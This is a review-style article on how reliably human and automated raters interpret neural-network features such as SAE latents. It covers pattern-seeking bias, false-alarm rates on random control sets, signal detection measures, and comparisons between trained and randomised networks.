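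Protein researchers can also compare latents with databases in which specialists have already recorded what parts of proteins do. *InterPLM* (2024) matched latents from a protein language model to the Swiss-Prot database. Up to 2,548 latents per layer had a strong match, compared with at most 46 neurons. A review, *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), describes similar work on the DNA model Evo 2, whose latents correlate with known parts of genes.

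Automatic comparison with a database can identify only the patterns that someone has entered in it. *InterPLM* found a cluster of latents that had no label from the Swiss-Prot database but responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Neither automatic comparison alone nor a lay rater would have explained that cluster.

None of these studies gave the same features to specialists and lay raters, so we don't know how often a lack of subject knowledge leads to either error. They also don't cover chess or medical coding, where patterns that take specialist knowledge to recognize should be common too.

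Without such a comparison, it is hard to decide which features to send to a specialist. Marks and colleagues asked their raters to score each unit's semantic complexity and interpretability, and a high complexity score might be a reason to consult a specialist. But a rater who sees no pattern cannot judge how complex it is.

### Why specialists may disagree more

Specialists have more labels to choose from. If three lay people and three pathologists looked at the same page of prostate-tissue images, the lay people might all write "pink tissue with holes", while the pathologists might write "cribriform glands", "poorly formed glands" and "Gleason pattern 4". The Gleason system grades prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, and both kinds of gland belong to pattern 4. The lay people would agree perfectly, but their label would give almost no information about the cancer.

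When each narrow label belongs to a single broad one, two people who agree on the narrow label must also agree on the broad one, so raw agreement can only stay the same or fall as labels get finer. The tissue outlines that Zafeiriou and colleagues used give a sense of how far agreement can fall. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues collected these outlines for *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025), recruiting 54 pathologists from ten countries. Three of the pathologists independently marked each of 1,015 images using a fixed list of terms.

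Fleiss' kappa for whether an image contained a given Gleason pattern ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 across the groups of three. For the finer terms, the study's preprint (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2024) gives average kappas of 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed ones, but overall kappas of only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.145 for single cells. Agreement on the most detailed terms was mostly in the "slight" band.

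Part of this drop may come from the study design. The pathologists saw each image with a Gleason score that other pathologists had already agreed on, which probably raised agreement on the broad patterns more than on the details. Some of the finer terms were also rare, so the prevalence problem may have lowered their kappas. All these raters judged tissue, so their kappas are only an indirect guide to how specialists would label latents.

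Specialists can disagree even on the broad categories. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* (2020) reports that a panel of 23 expert pathologists failed to reach a two-thirds majority on 36 of 87 cases.

People with more knowledge sometimes agree more, though. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* cites kappas of 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists for Gleason scores, but 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists in urological pathology. The specialists probably agree more because they have more practice with the same official scale. People who label features have no official scale, so specialists may use different classifications. One haematologist might name a latent after the appearance of the cells and another after the genetic subtype of the leukaemia, and both could be right.

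### Knowledge can make a weak label convincing

A specialist can also think of more reasons why a pattern makes sense. Dasdelen and colleagues report that the latents that experts accepted for one leukaemia subtype showed immature cells with granules and signs suggesting anaemia. Anaemia is common in acute leukaemia, so a specialist could have given an equally plausible explanation if those latents had come from the other subtype. Dasdelen and colleagues describe no comparison set of latents that did not differ between the diseases, so we can't tell how often the experts would have accepted one.

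In the search study, the five clinicians' averaged ratings never wrongly predicted that a latent would be active. This is evidence that specialists are not too quick to see a match, but only weak evidence, because averaging can hide one person's false alarms, the clinicians were checking descriptions against passages rather than coming up with explanations themselves, and the inactive passages may have been easy to reject.

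Sometimes the relevant knowledge belongs to a different profession. Witte and colleagues looked for latents that could be used to tell which of two scanners had produced a tissue image. Many of these latents responded to similar or identical areas of tissue on both scanners, and some also responded to the empty background. A pathologist who saw only the highlighted tissue could name it accurately without suspecting that the latent's activation also depended on the scanner. A technician who knew how the two machines differ might have noticed that dependence.

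## How often do people find a pattern in an arbitrary set?

The most useful figure comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which mixed random sets of sentences in with sentences that strongly activated a neuron. An annotator working alone found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. People tend to see order in random material, but random sets also often contain something that several items really share.

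### The psychology of seeing order

Early writers on psychosis used "apophenia" for the "unmotivated seeing of connections", a phrase quoted in *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy*. Healthy people have a milder version called pattern-seeking bias, the tendency to find a coherent theme in an arbitrary set of items.

Much of the evidence comes from coin tosses. In a long run of fair tosses, each result differs from the one before about half the time. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, reviewed studies in which people picked out or rated the most random-looking sequences. The sequences that looked most random to them usually switched about 60% of the time, so real chance looks too clumped to most people. People also judged a grid of black and white cells with 51% switching between neighbours to be less random than one with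 63%.

Falk and Konold propose that people judge how random a sequence is by trying to find a short description of it, and see it as random when they fail. In their experiments, the difficulty of encoding a sequence was a better predictor of how random it seemed than its objective randomness was. This explanation applies well to feature rating. If raters work the same way, "no pattern" means that the rater tried some descriptions and gave up. A rater who is more patient or knows more categories would then find descriptions for more sets, including arbitrary ones.

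The best-known example of this bias came from a mistake by the researchers. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again, was an illusion. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) found an error in their calculation of chance. If someone tosses a fair coin three times and notes what follows each head, the expected share of heads among the noted tosses is 5/12, not 1/2. In 100 tosses, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is about 0.35. The 1985 study used the wrong baseline, and its data show real streaks once the baseline is corrected. The finding about which coin sequences look random does not depend on that calculation. But it is hard to tell whether someone saw a pattern that was not there before working out what chance would produce.

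Instructions also affect what people see. In *Connecting the dots*, van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) showed people sequences of ten random coin tosses and asked them to guess the next toss. They told one group to look for a pattern and trust their intuition. They told the other group that the sequences came from a random-number website and that every toss was 50–50. Afterwards, on a scale from 1 ("totally random") to 7 ("totally showed a pattern"), the first group's ratings averaged 4.03 and the second group's 3.32. Some of that gap may come from the second group repeating what they had been told, but even their average was well above 1. People who rate features normally get instructions like the first group's.

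Words are closer than coins to what feature raters see. In *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency* (Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw three words for 1.5 seconds, then had two seconds to say whether the words were related. "Deep, salt, foam" are related through "sea", while "dream, ball, book" were chosen to have no common link. The 35 healthy participants called 28% of the unrelated triads coherent, against 47% of the related ones. The 47% leaves out triads for which people could name the link, so it understates how well they did. Feature raters have much longer to look, and could use the time either to reject a weak theme or to think of one, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would see a link between unrelated items more or less often.

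### How chance supplies real patterns

Suppose a rater looks at ten sentences and counts anything shared by at least three of them as a pattern. A property found in 5% of all sentences, such as mentioning the weather, will appear in at least three of ten random sentences about 1.2% of the time. The probability comes from the binomial formula

P(at least 3 of 10) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10(0.05)(0.95⁹) − 45(0.05²)(0.95⁸) ≈ 0.0115

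The terms being subtracted are the chances that none, one or two of the sentences have the property.

Such a rare coincidence matters because raters look for any pattern, rather than deciding in advance to look for weather. If they would notice any of 100 independent properties, each with a base rate of 5%, at least one property would appear three times in about 69% of arbitrary sets (1 − (1 − 0.0115)¹⁰⁰). Those sets would contain a pattern by this definition, and a rater who reported it would be describing the sentences correctly.

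Requiring more of the items to share the property reduces these coincidences very quickly:

| Sentences that must share the property | One property chosen in advance | Any of 100 properties |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 69% |
| at least 4 of 10 | 0.10% | 10% |
| at least 5 of 10 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

The results are just as sensitive to how common the properties are. With a base rate of 2% instead of 5%, some property would appear three times in only 8% of sets, and with a base rate of 10%, in nearly all of them. Broad themes such as "history" or "people doing things" are therefore much weaker evidence than narrow ones, even if they cover the same number of examples.

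The figure of 100 is only an illustration. Real properties overlap, which leaves fewer independent chances for a coincidence. For example, sentences about football also tend to contain numbers and proper names. But a rater can consider topic, genre, tense, punctuation, length and much else, and can invent a category to fit the examples.

Searching through many units makes the problem worse. Even under the strictest rule in the table, about six in every 1,000 arbitrary sets would contain a coincidence, and a researcher who picked the clearest examples for a paper would tend to pick those sets. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) similarly notes that when thousands of SAE latents are statistically tested against any chosen variable, many will appear to correlate with it by chance. A person reading one page of examples from a single latent can also find a match by chance, because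 there are thousands of possible themes.

### Ten sentences from BERT, and ten at random

Bolukbasi and colleagues set out to find meaningful neurons in BERT, not to study raters. Their early interpretations kept failing when they switched to a different collection of text.

The researchers ran BERT over 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection of other Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's activations at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, which gave 768 numbers, one for each neuron. They also tested randomly chosen directions.

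The researchers were the annotators, and two of them judged each page. A page showed ten sentences from one collection, which were either the ones that most strongly activated a neuron, the ones that most strongly activated a random direction, or ones drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the sentences were random. Any property shared by at least three sentences counted as a pattern, including similar length.

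| Source of the ten sentences | Pages | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Split | Yes rate per annotator* | Scott's pi* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 84% | 0.70 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 91% | −0.10 |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 33% | 0.14 |

\* Calculated from the published counts; not in the paper.

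The paper's 14% rate for random sets counts only the sets in which both annotators found a pattern. Many feature studies rely on one person per feature, so the comparable figure for them is the 33% in the next-to-last column, which is 19 yes answers out of 58. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (52%). Because there were so few sets, the 95% interval for the single-annotator rate is wide, from roughly 21% to 46%.

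The annotators also showed little agreement about which random sets had patterns. Both said yes to four of the 29 pages, when about three would be expected if each had said yes to a random third. A pi of 0.14 is only slightly above chance, although its interval (about −0.26 to 0.54) is very wide. Pi was much higher for neurons. The negative pi for random directions again reflects the prevalence problem, because the annotators never both rejected a page.

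How often annotators found a pattern in random sets depended heavily on the text. Neither annotator found one in any of the five sets of Quora questions, but across the 18 sets from the two Wikipedia collections, they found one in 15 of 36 judgements (42%). Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some collections concentrate on particular topics. Ten sentences drawn at random from a collection full of place names and dates will be full of them too, so an annotator who reports "geography" has correctly described the whole collection. If an annotator gave the same label to a neuron's top sentences, it would be little evidence about the neuron.

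Patterns in random sets also covered fewer of the ten sentences, averaging 5.05, compared with 6.80 for neurons and 6.89 for random directions. Even so, a property found in 5% of all sentences would almost never appear in five or more of the ten by chance, though one found in 30% would do so 15% of the time. The annotators probably ignored many coincidences that covered only three sentences and reported themes that were either very common or loosely defined.

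The six annotators found patterns at very different rates. Two recorded just under 0.6 patterns per direction (23 in 40 and 30 in 52), three recorded between 0.8 and 0.95, and one recorded 1.6 (40 in 25). The annotator with the highest rate may not have been the most lenient, because splitting one theme into several also raises the count. The annotators also saw different pages, and the table evidently covers more than the main results, since it lists 204 annotations and two per page would make 174. Even so, the differences are too large to be mainly chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some patterns come more from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination" than from the sentences.

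### Patterns that are real but change with the text

The sentences that most strongly activated random directions often did resemble each other, so the 82% for those directions is not a false-alarm rate. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences for almost any direction may be near neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among each direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions that annotators had found meaningful (a score of 0.026) than for the other directions (0.010).

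The same unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, so an annotator could see nested quotation marks on several neurons' pages and count them as a pattern each time. Patterns remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences, so outliers are not the whole explanation.

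The researchers' favourite example is neuron 221. The Quora sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, such as 16 June 2006, and those from novels described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A rater who had seen only one of these sets could have written a confident label, and another rater would probably have agreed with it.

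After the team grouped patterns that meant the same thing, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That average may be based on fewer than 25 neurons. The counts for the separate collections add up to 25, so the experiment seems to have had 25 pages from neurons, and some of those pages must have shown the same neuron on different text.

Some directions in BERT did have a steadier meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs the team checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four collections. Within a single collection, it held for 23% to 30% of pairs. Most of the patterns someone found in one collection would therefore fail in at least one of the others.

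### Thirty tokens from real and random vectors

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with lists of words. It studied value vectors, fixed lists of numbers that a language model scales and adds to its running representation of a token. Multiplying a value vector by the model's vocabulary table scores each token by how strongly the vector promotes it as the next word. Raters saw the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector, without any surrounding text.

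The raters were graduate students in natural language processing. They were instructed to look for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 tokens, assign each token to a pattern or to none, and mark each pattern as semantic (such as animals) or syntactic (such as plurals). They rated 160 vectors from WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text, and 120 from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For comparison, they also rated lists from ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

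| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens tied to a concept, real vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Tokens tied to a concept, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Concepts per real vector | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Concepts per random vector | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Random vectors therefore scored about two-fifths as high as real ones. These percentages count tokens, not lists, so they don't directly give a false-alarm rate. But random vectors averaged about half a concept each, so at most about half of the random lists can have contained one.

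Real and random vectors differed more in the kinds of pattern raters found than in the totals, so counting only semantic concepts would have made the random vectors look much less meaningful. In WikiLM, raters found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the random lists, so every pattern they found there must have belonged to a third category, names. Geva and colleagues added that category for WikiLM because names make up so much of its vocabulary. If a fifth of the vocabulary were names, 30 tokens drawn at random would include at least four names 88% of the time. In GPT-2, raters tied 24.9% of the tokens from real vectors to semantic concepts but only 4% of those from random ones.

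These random lists were less arbitrary than Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sentences, because each contained the top tokens for a random vector. A model tends to represent similar words in similar ways, so a vector that happens to favour one surname may favour others. This seems to have happened with WikiLM. Raters tied an average of 6.8 of the 30 tokens in each random list to a concept, but found only about half a concept per list, so a typical concept covered around 14 tokens. Chance alone would rarely put so many related tokens in one list, so some of the 22.7% probably reflects real similarity rather than overeager rating. The task description also does not mention hiding from the raters which vectors were random.

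Geva and colleagues were more worried about people missing real patterns than seeing false ones. They think their results underestimate how many concepts the real vectors have, because the task is hard. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average. Many tokens were rare words, fragments or words with several meanings, and recognizing some patterns, such as villages in Europe near rivers, took outside knowledge.

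The researchers' worked example includes both a missed word and a pattern that should not have counted. The rater found a pattern of 24 words for position or order, including "front", "rear", "before" and "aft", but left out "hind". The dictionary description that the researchers had automatically added beside "hind" was of a spotted fish. The rater also recorded "Name", "surname" and "name" as a second pattern, although the rules require at least four words.

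### Hits, false alarms and the response threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separately measures how well raters distinguish real patterns from arbitrary sets and how readily they report a pattern. The hit rate is the share of sets with a real pattern in which the rater reports one. The false-alarm rate is the share of arbitrary sets in which the rater reports a pattern. The response threshold is how much evidence the rater needs before reporting a pattern. Lowering it raises both rates.

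Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, used the usual formulas for sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c):

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell the two kinds of set apart, and a negative c means the rater is lenient.

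The single annotator for BERT found patterns in 84% of the neurons' pages and 33% of the random ones. If these were hit and false-alarm rates, d′ would be roughly 1.4 and c roughly −0.27, which is somewhat lenient. Another rater with the same d′ but a stricter threshold (c = 0.5) would find patterns in 59% of the neurons' pages and 11% of the random ones. Two equally good raters would therefore differ by 25 percentage points in the share of neurons they reported as interpretable. The 84% is only a stand-in for a hit rate, because some neurons may have no pattern. To measure a true hit rate, researchers would need pages with patterns they had planted themselves.

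Müller and Hartmann tested what changes the threshold for reporting a pattern. They showed 723 people noisy grey images, asking half of them whether each image contained a face and the other half whether it contained a house. In one block of 100 trials, half the images contained the face or house. In the next block, either a quarter or three-quarters did, and the researchers told participants which proportion to expect.

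| Images that contained a face or house | False alarms on pure noise |
|---|---|
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 75% | 26% |

People reported more faces and houses in pure noise when they expected more of them. In the BERT experiment, two-thirds of the pages came from neurons or random directions, so annotators had good reason to expect a pattern and may have accepted weak evidence of one. A rater who works through hundreds of latents chosen for their interpretability will probably accept even weaker evidence.

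Differences between tasks also mattered more than the beliefs that Müller and Hartmann set out to study. False alarms were more common for houses (25%) than for faces (17%), perhaps because the houses varied more. Belief in the paranormal had a small effect, and age, sex and education had no detectable one. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, which used another noise-image task, the false-alarm rate was only 10%. A feature study therefore can't rely on a single human false-alarm rate and has to measure its own, with its own raters and kind of example.

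Müller and Hartmann also removed two of their pure-noise images after an unusual number of people reported a signal in them. When the researchers looked, they could see accidental facial features too. Random sentences can likewise share a topic by chance. Checking whether several raters report the *same* theme in a control set would help separate accidental patterns from imagined ones.

### What control sets can tell a feature study

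A study that hides control sets of random examples among its real pages can correct its results for false alarms. If F is the false-alarm rate on the control sets and H is the hit rate, the share of real pages that have a pattern can be estimated from the share Y that raters accept:

true share = (Y − F) / (H − F)

Dalvi and colleagues' annotators accepted 87.1% of BERT's word clusters. If they would have accepted every cluster with a real pattern and 33% of arbitrary ones, the true share of clusters with a real pattern would be about 81%. The same correction would lower a result of 50% to 25%, because false alarms inflate the result more when fewer clusters have a real pattern.

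False positives also affect how far to trust a single label. Suppose a rater finds a pattern in 84% of the latents that have one and in 33% of those that don't. If 80% of all latents have a pattern, then 91% of the latents the rater labels will have one. If only 10% do, that figure drops to 22%, and the rest of the labels will describe coincidences.

Control pages should also come from the same text as the real pages, since the false-alarm rate for random sentences ranged from zero on Quora to 42% on Wikipedia. If the real pages highlight the active token, the control pages need highlighting too, or raters will recognise them. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 33% to within 10 percentage points takes around 85 controls. A rater with no false alarms on 20 controls could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

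Control sets measure how often raters find patterns in arbitrary examples, while random directions and features of untrained networks test whether the unit being studied is special. The BERT experiment shows why a study may need both. Its annotators were much more likely to find patterns in neurons' sentences than in random ones, which is evidence that they were responding to something real. But they found patterns just as often for random directions, so the neurons had no advantage over those directions.

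In the intruder test that Paulo and Belrose used on SAE latents, lenient raters can't raise their scores by saying yes more often. The intruder is a passage that activates another latent, so it doesn't stand out merely because it is ordinary text. Someone who sees imaginary themes everywhere will still do no better than chance on an arbitrary set. But the test doesn't measure how often that person would write a label for the set.

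A threshold is still needed, but the researcher sets it instead of the rater. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2026 study of a protein model, tested each of 141 latents in 24 to 54 intruder trials, with a language model as the judge. It counts a latent as interpretable if the judge found the intruder at least half the time. Guessing would do that well for at most about one latent in 1,000. The judge did significantly better than chance on 61 latents at the usual 5% level, which is a weaker test. If none of the 141 latents had a pattern, about seven could have passed the weaker test by luck, compared with fewer than one under the stricter rule.

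## If raters agree on a pattern, does the network represent it?

The network does not necessarily represent a pattern that raters agree on. Agreement is good evidence that the examples share a pattern, but the examples can share one for reasons unrelated to what the network computes. Suppose a researcher draws a unit's top-activating examples from a collection of football reports. Ten independent raters might all label the unit "football". They would be right about the examples, but almost any other unit would get the same label.

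### Two different mistakes

A rater reports a false pattern by naming a theme that the examples don't share, and misattributes a real theme by crediting it to the unit when it comes from somewhere else.

Comparing raters helps expose imagined patterns, because people often imagine them in different sets of examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did with random sets of sentences. It can't expose a real pattern that is wrongly attributed to the network, because every rater sees that pattern. The same annotators agreed on patterns about as often for random directions in BERT as for neurons.

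The text collection is one source of such themes, and the way a network clusters similar inputs is another.

A pattern that raters see in a latent may also come from the SAE itself. Researchers fit the SAE after the network is trained, and it may divide the activations differently from the way later layers use them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random starting points. SAEs with 131,000 latents each had only 30% of them in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to decompose activations but does not give a complete list of the features a network uses.

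*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example of how raters can agree on a pattern that the network doesn't use as a unit. Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because then only one latent has to be active at a time instead of two. Raters would all write "blue squares" for one of these latents, and the label would predict its activation perfectly. But the later layers use "blue" and "square" separately, and the SAE has no latent for either.

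### Networks with random weights

Researchers can test where patterns come from by destroying what a network has learned and seeing which patterns remain. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model. The weights kept their overall distribution but lost the structure they had gained in training. The researchers then trained an SAE on the shuffled model.

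Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret these in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the text alone does.

That conclusion rests on the researchers' own reading of latents they knew came from a shuffled model. As their base64 latent had shown, failing to find a rule doesn't prove there is none.

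Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model. An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the network.

| Version | What the researchers did |
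|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model unchanged |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Redrew every weight at random, keeping each matrix's mean and variance |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained tables that convert tokens to numbers and back |
| Step 0 | Used the model as it was before any training |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time it appeared |

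The language model Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which Heap and colleagues see as consistent with the results for the one-layer model.

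The noise control suggests an explanation. In the randomised versions, a word such as "Stark" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. The random layers transform those numbers consistently, so the SAE can still devote a latent to "Stark". In the noise control, "Stark" has no fixed numbers for a latent to pick out.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

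H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy H is 0 for a latent that responds to only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

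The difference was also visible in individual latents from the largest model. In the randomised versions, labels tended to predict activations less well for latents that responded to many tokens. The trained version had some latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Averaging the scores hid these latents.

### A trained network with a partly random dictionary

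*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested the SAE instead of the network. It used the fully trained language model Gemma 2 2B but restricted what its SAEs could learn. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. The experiments either fixed one of these parts at random values or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

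The judge was again a language model, GPT-4o-mini. It wrote a label for each of 200 latents, then used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.50. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and the best of the restricted ones scored 0.87.

The restricted SAE that came so close was the one with a limited decoder and a freely trained encoder. The encoder determines which examples activate a latent, and therefore what appears on a rater's page. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

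Even the limited decoder had room to match true features substantially, though not closely. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature would almost never lie within that range. But a direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it (√(1 − 0.8²)), whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

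The result shows that a latent can have a convincing label even though its decoder direction is far from any feature in the network. It doesn't show that the examples on the latent's page are arbitrary.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to check which ones an SAE recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200, and almost all of those were among the most common. Those SAEs still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

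### Would people be fooled in the same way?

Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues measured human ratings, so the similar scores reflect what language models could label and predict. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...*, a forum discussion of the first version of Heap and colleagues' work, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because single-token latents are the easiest kind for a language model to explain. Another expected latents from random networks to be "qualitatively much worse" than those from real ones.

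The latents that Heap and colleagues published suggest that people might be fooled even more easily than the judge if they only had to say whether a pattern existed. The paper's appendix shows a random sample of nine latents from the three randomised versions of the largest model, with three examples for each. In each of the nine, every highlighted token is the same word or fragment: "trainers", "papers", "Fest", "lat", "small", "tasks", "Pul", "Stark" and "Christian". Any careful rater would find a pattern in each. Of the three latents shown from the trained model, one responds to "Security" and another mostly to "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development". The third responds to parts of computer code and an unreadable symbol, and many raters would probably write "no pattern" for it.

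People would also write better labels than the language model did for some of these latents. One latent is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The model labeled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A person would probably write "the word Stark", which is much more accurate. Human labels might therefore raise the random network's score.

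But people can also notice what kind of pattern they are looking at. Someone who read 50 pages from each network would soon see that one set consisted almost entirely of repeated words, as Bricken and colleagues saw with their shuffled model. A study would miss this difference if it only asked raters whether they saw a pattern, or only scored how specific their labels were, because "the word Stark" is as specific as a label can be. It could instead ask raters whether the highlighted tokens have anything in common besides their spelling, or count the different tokens without using raters.

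The little human evidence on the restricted SAEs comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who read the examples for the best-scoring latents and found that many had a single abstract theme, such as words expressing kindness. Because they knew where the latents came from and chose the best-scoring ones, this doesn't show how often a typical rater would find a theme. It does show that some of the examples look convincing to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini.

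It would be simple to run a blinded comparison in which raters label a mix of latents from trained and randomised networks without knowing which are which. The closest test with human raters compared neurons with random directions in BERT, but BERT was fully trained, so even the pages for random directions could reflect structure it had learned.

### When the pattern comes from the input

The labels in these results may still be correct. When a latent in a random network responds to "Stark", a label that mentions "Stark" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may be faithfully interpreting the simple processing that a random network does.

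Their mathematical argument supports this. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few entries from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz, where most of the numbers in z are zero. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The dictionary has changed, but the same few entries are active, so an SAE may be able to find them again. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but the structure often survived these in small simulations. Random networks sometimes made their inputs look sparser, so some of the apparent structure may come from the network rather than the text.

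The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of the label. It doesn't support the further claim that the network *learned* to represent the pattern, or that later layers use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to test the claim about learning. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper compares a trained network with many randomised copies of it, instead of with guessing. If T is the trained network's score and B is the number of randomised copies, then

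p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT were much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

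A third experiment tested how well the activations of a small Pythia model predict the latitude and longitude of places. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and this fell to about 38% after they had passed through randomised layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they were clearly ahead of the randomised ones. Most of the geographical information was therefore already in the embeddings. But the embeddings had also been trained, so the comparison measures only the part of the network's learning that the layers added.

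A rating study could do the same by subtracting the share of latents that raters find interpretable in a randomised network from the share in the trained one. If the share were 80% in the trained network and 60% in the randomised one, training would have added 20 percentage points. Most of the patterns behind the 60% might be real, so that figure would not be a false-alarm rate. The 20-point difference also would not mean that only a fifth of the trained network's latents matter. A trained language model needs to keep track of individual words, so its "Stark" latent could be important even though a random network has one too.

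Other evidence also suggests that training changes the latents themselves. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared how latents relate to each other in different networks. These relations were much less similar between randomised and trained networks than between two trained networks. The small remaining similarity was consistent with simple latents that respond to single tokens.

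### Evidence from other texts

Examples from a second dataset can show whether a theme comes from the text collection, as it did for BERT neurons that seemed to mean something different in each dataset. The label "football", for instance, would no longer fit its unit if the examples came from cookery books. But a "Stark" latent in a random network would pass this test, because it would respond to "Stark" in any collection.

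Weaker activations show whether the label applies beyond the extreme cases. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their text. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens that activated the latent most strongly, but only 25% of those that barely activated it. That 25% is almost 200 times the base rate, so the label is informative even for weak activations, though it would be wrong for most of them. This may be because the latent's direction differs slightly from the one the network uses.

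Top-activating examples also can't show what a latent misses. To test for this, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* gives a language model 15 examples that activate a latent, asks for ten similar texts, and measures how many of the new texts activate the latent. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

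The language model could have caused the failures, so the researchers also ran a blinded check in which human annotators compared single texts with a latent's real examples. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from those examples, almost the same as the 83% for texts that did activate it. They could see what the examples had in common but not what made the latent respond to some texts and not others.

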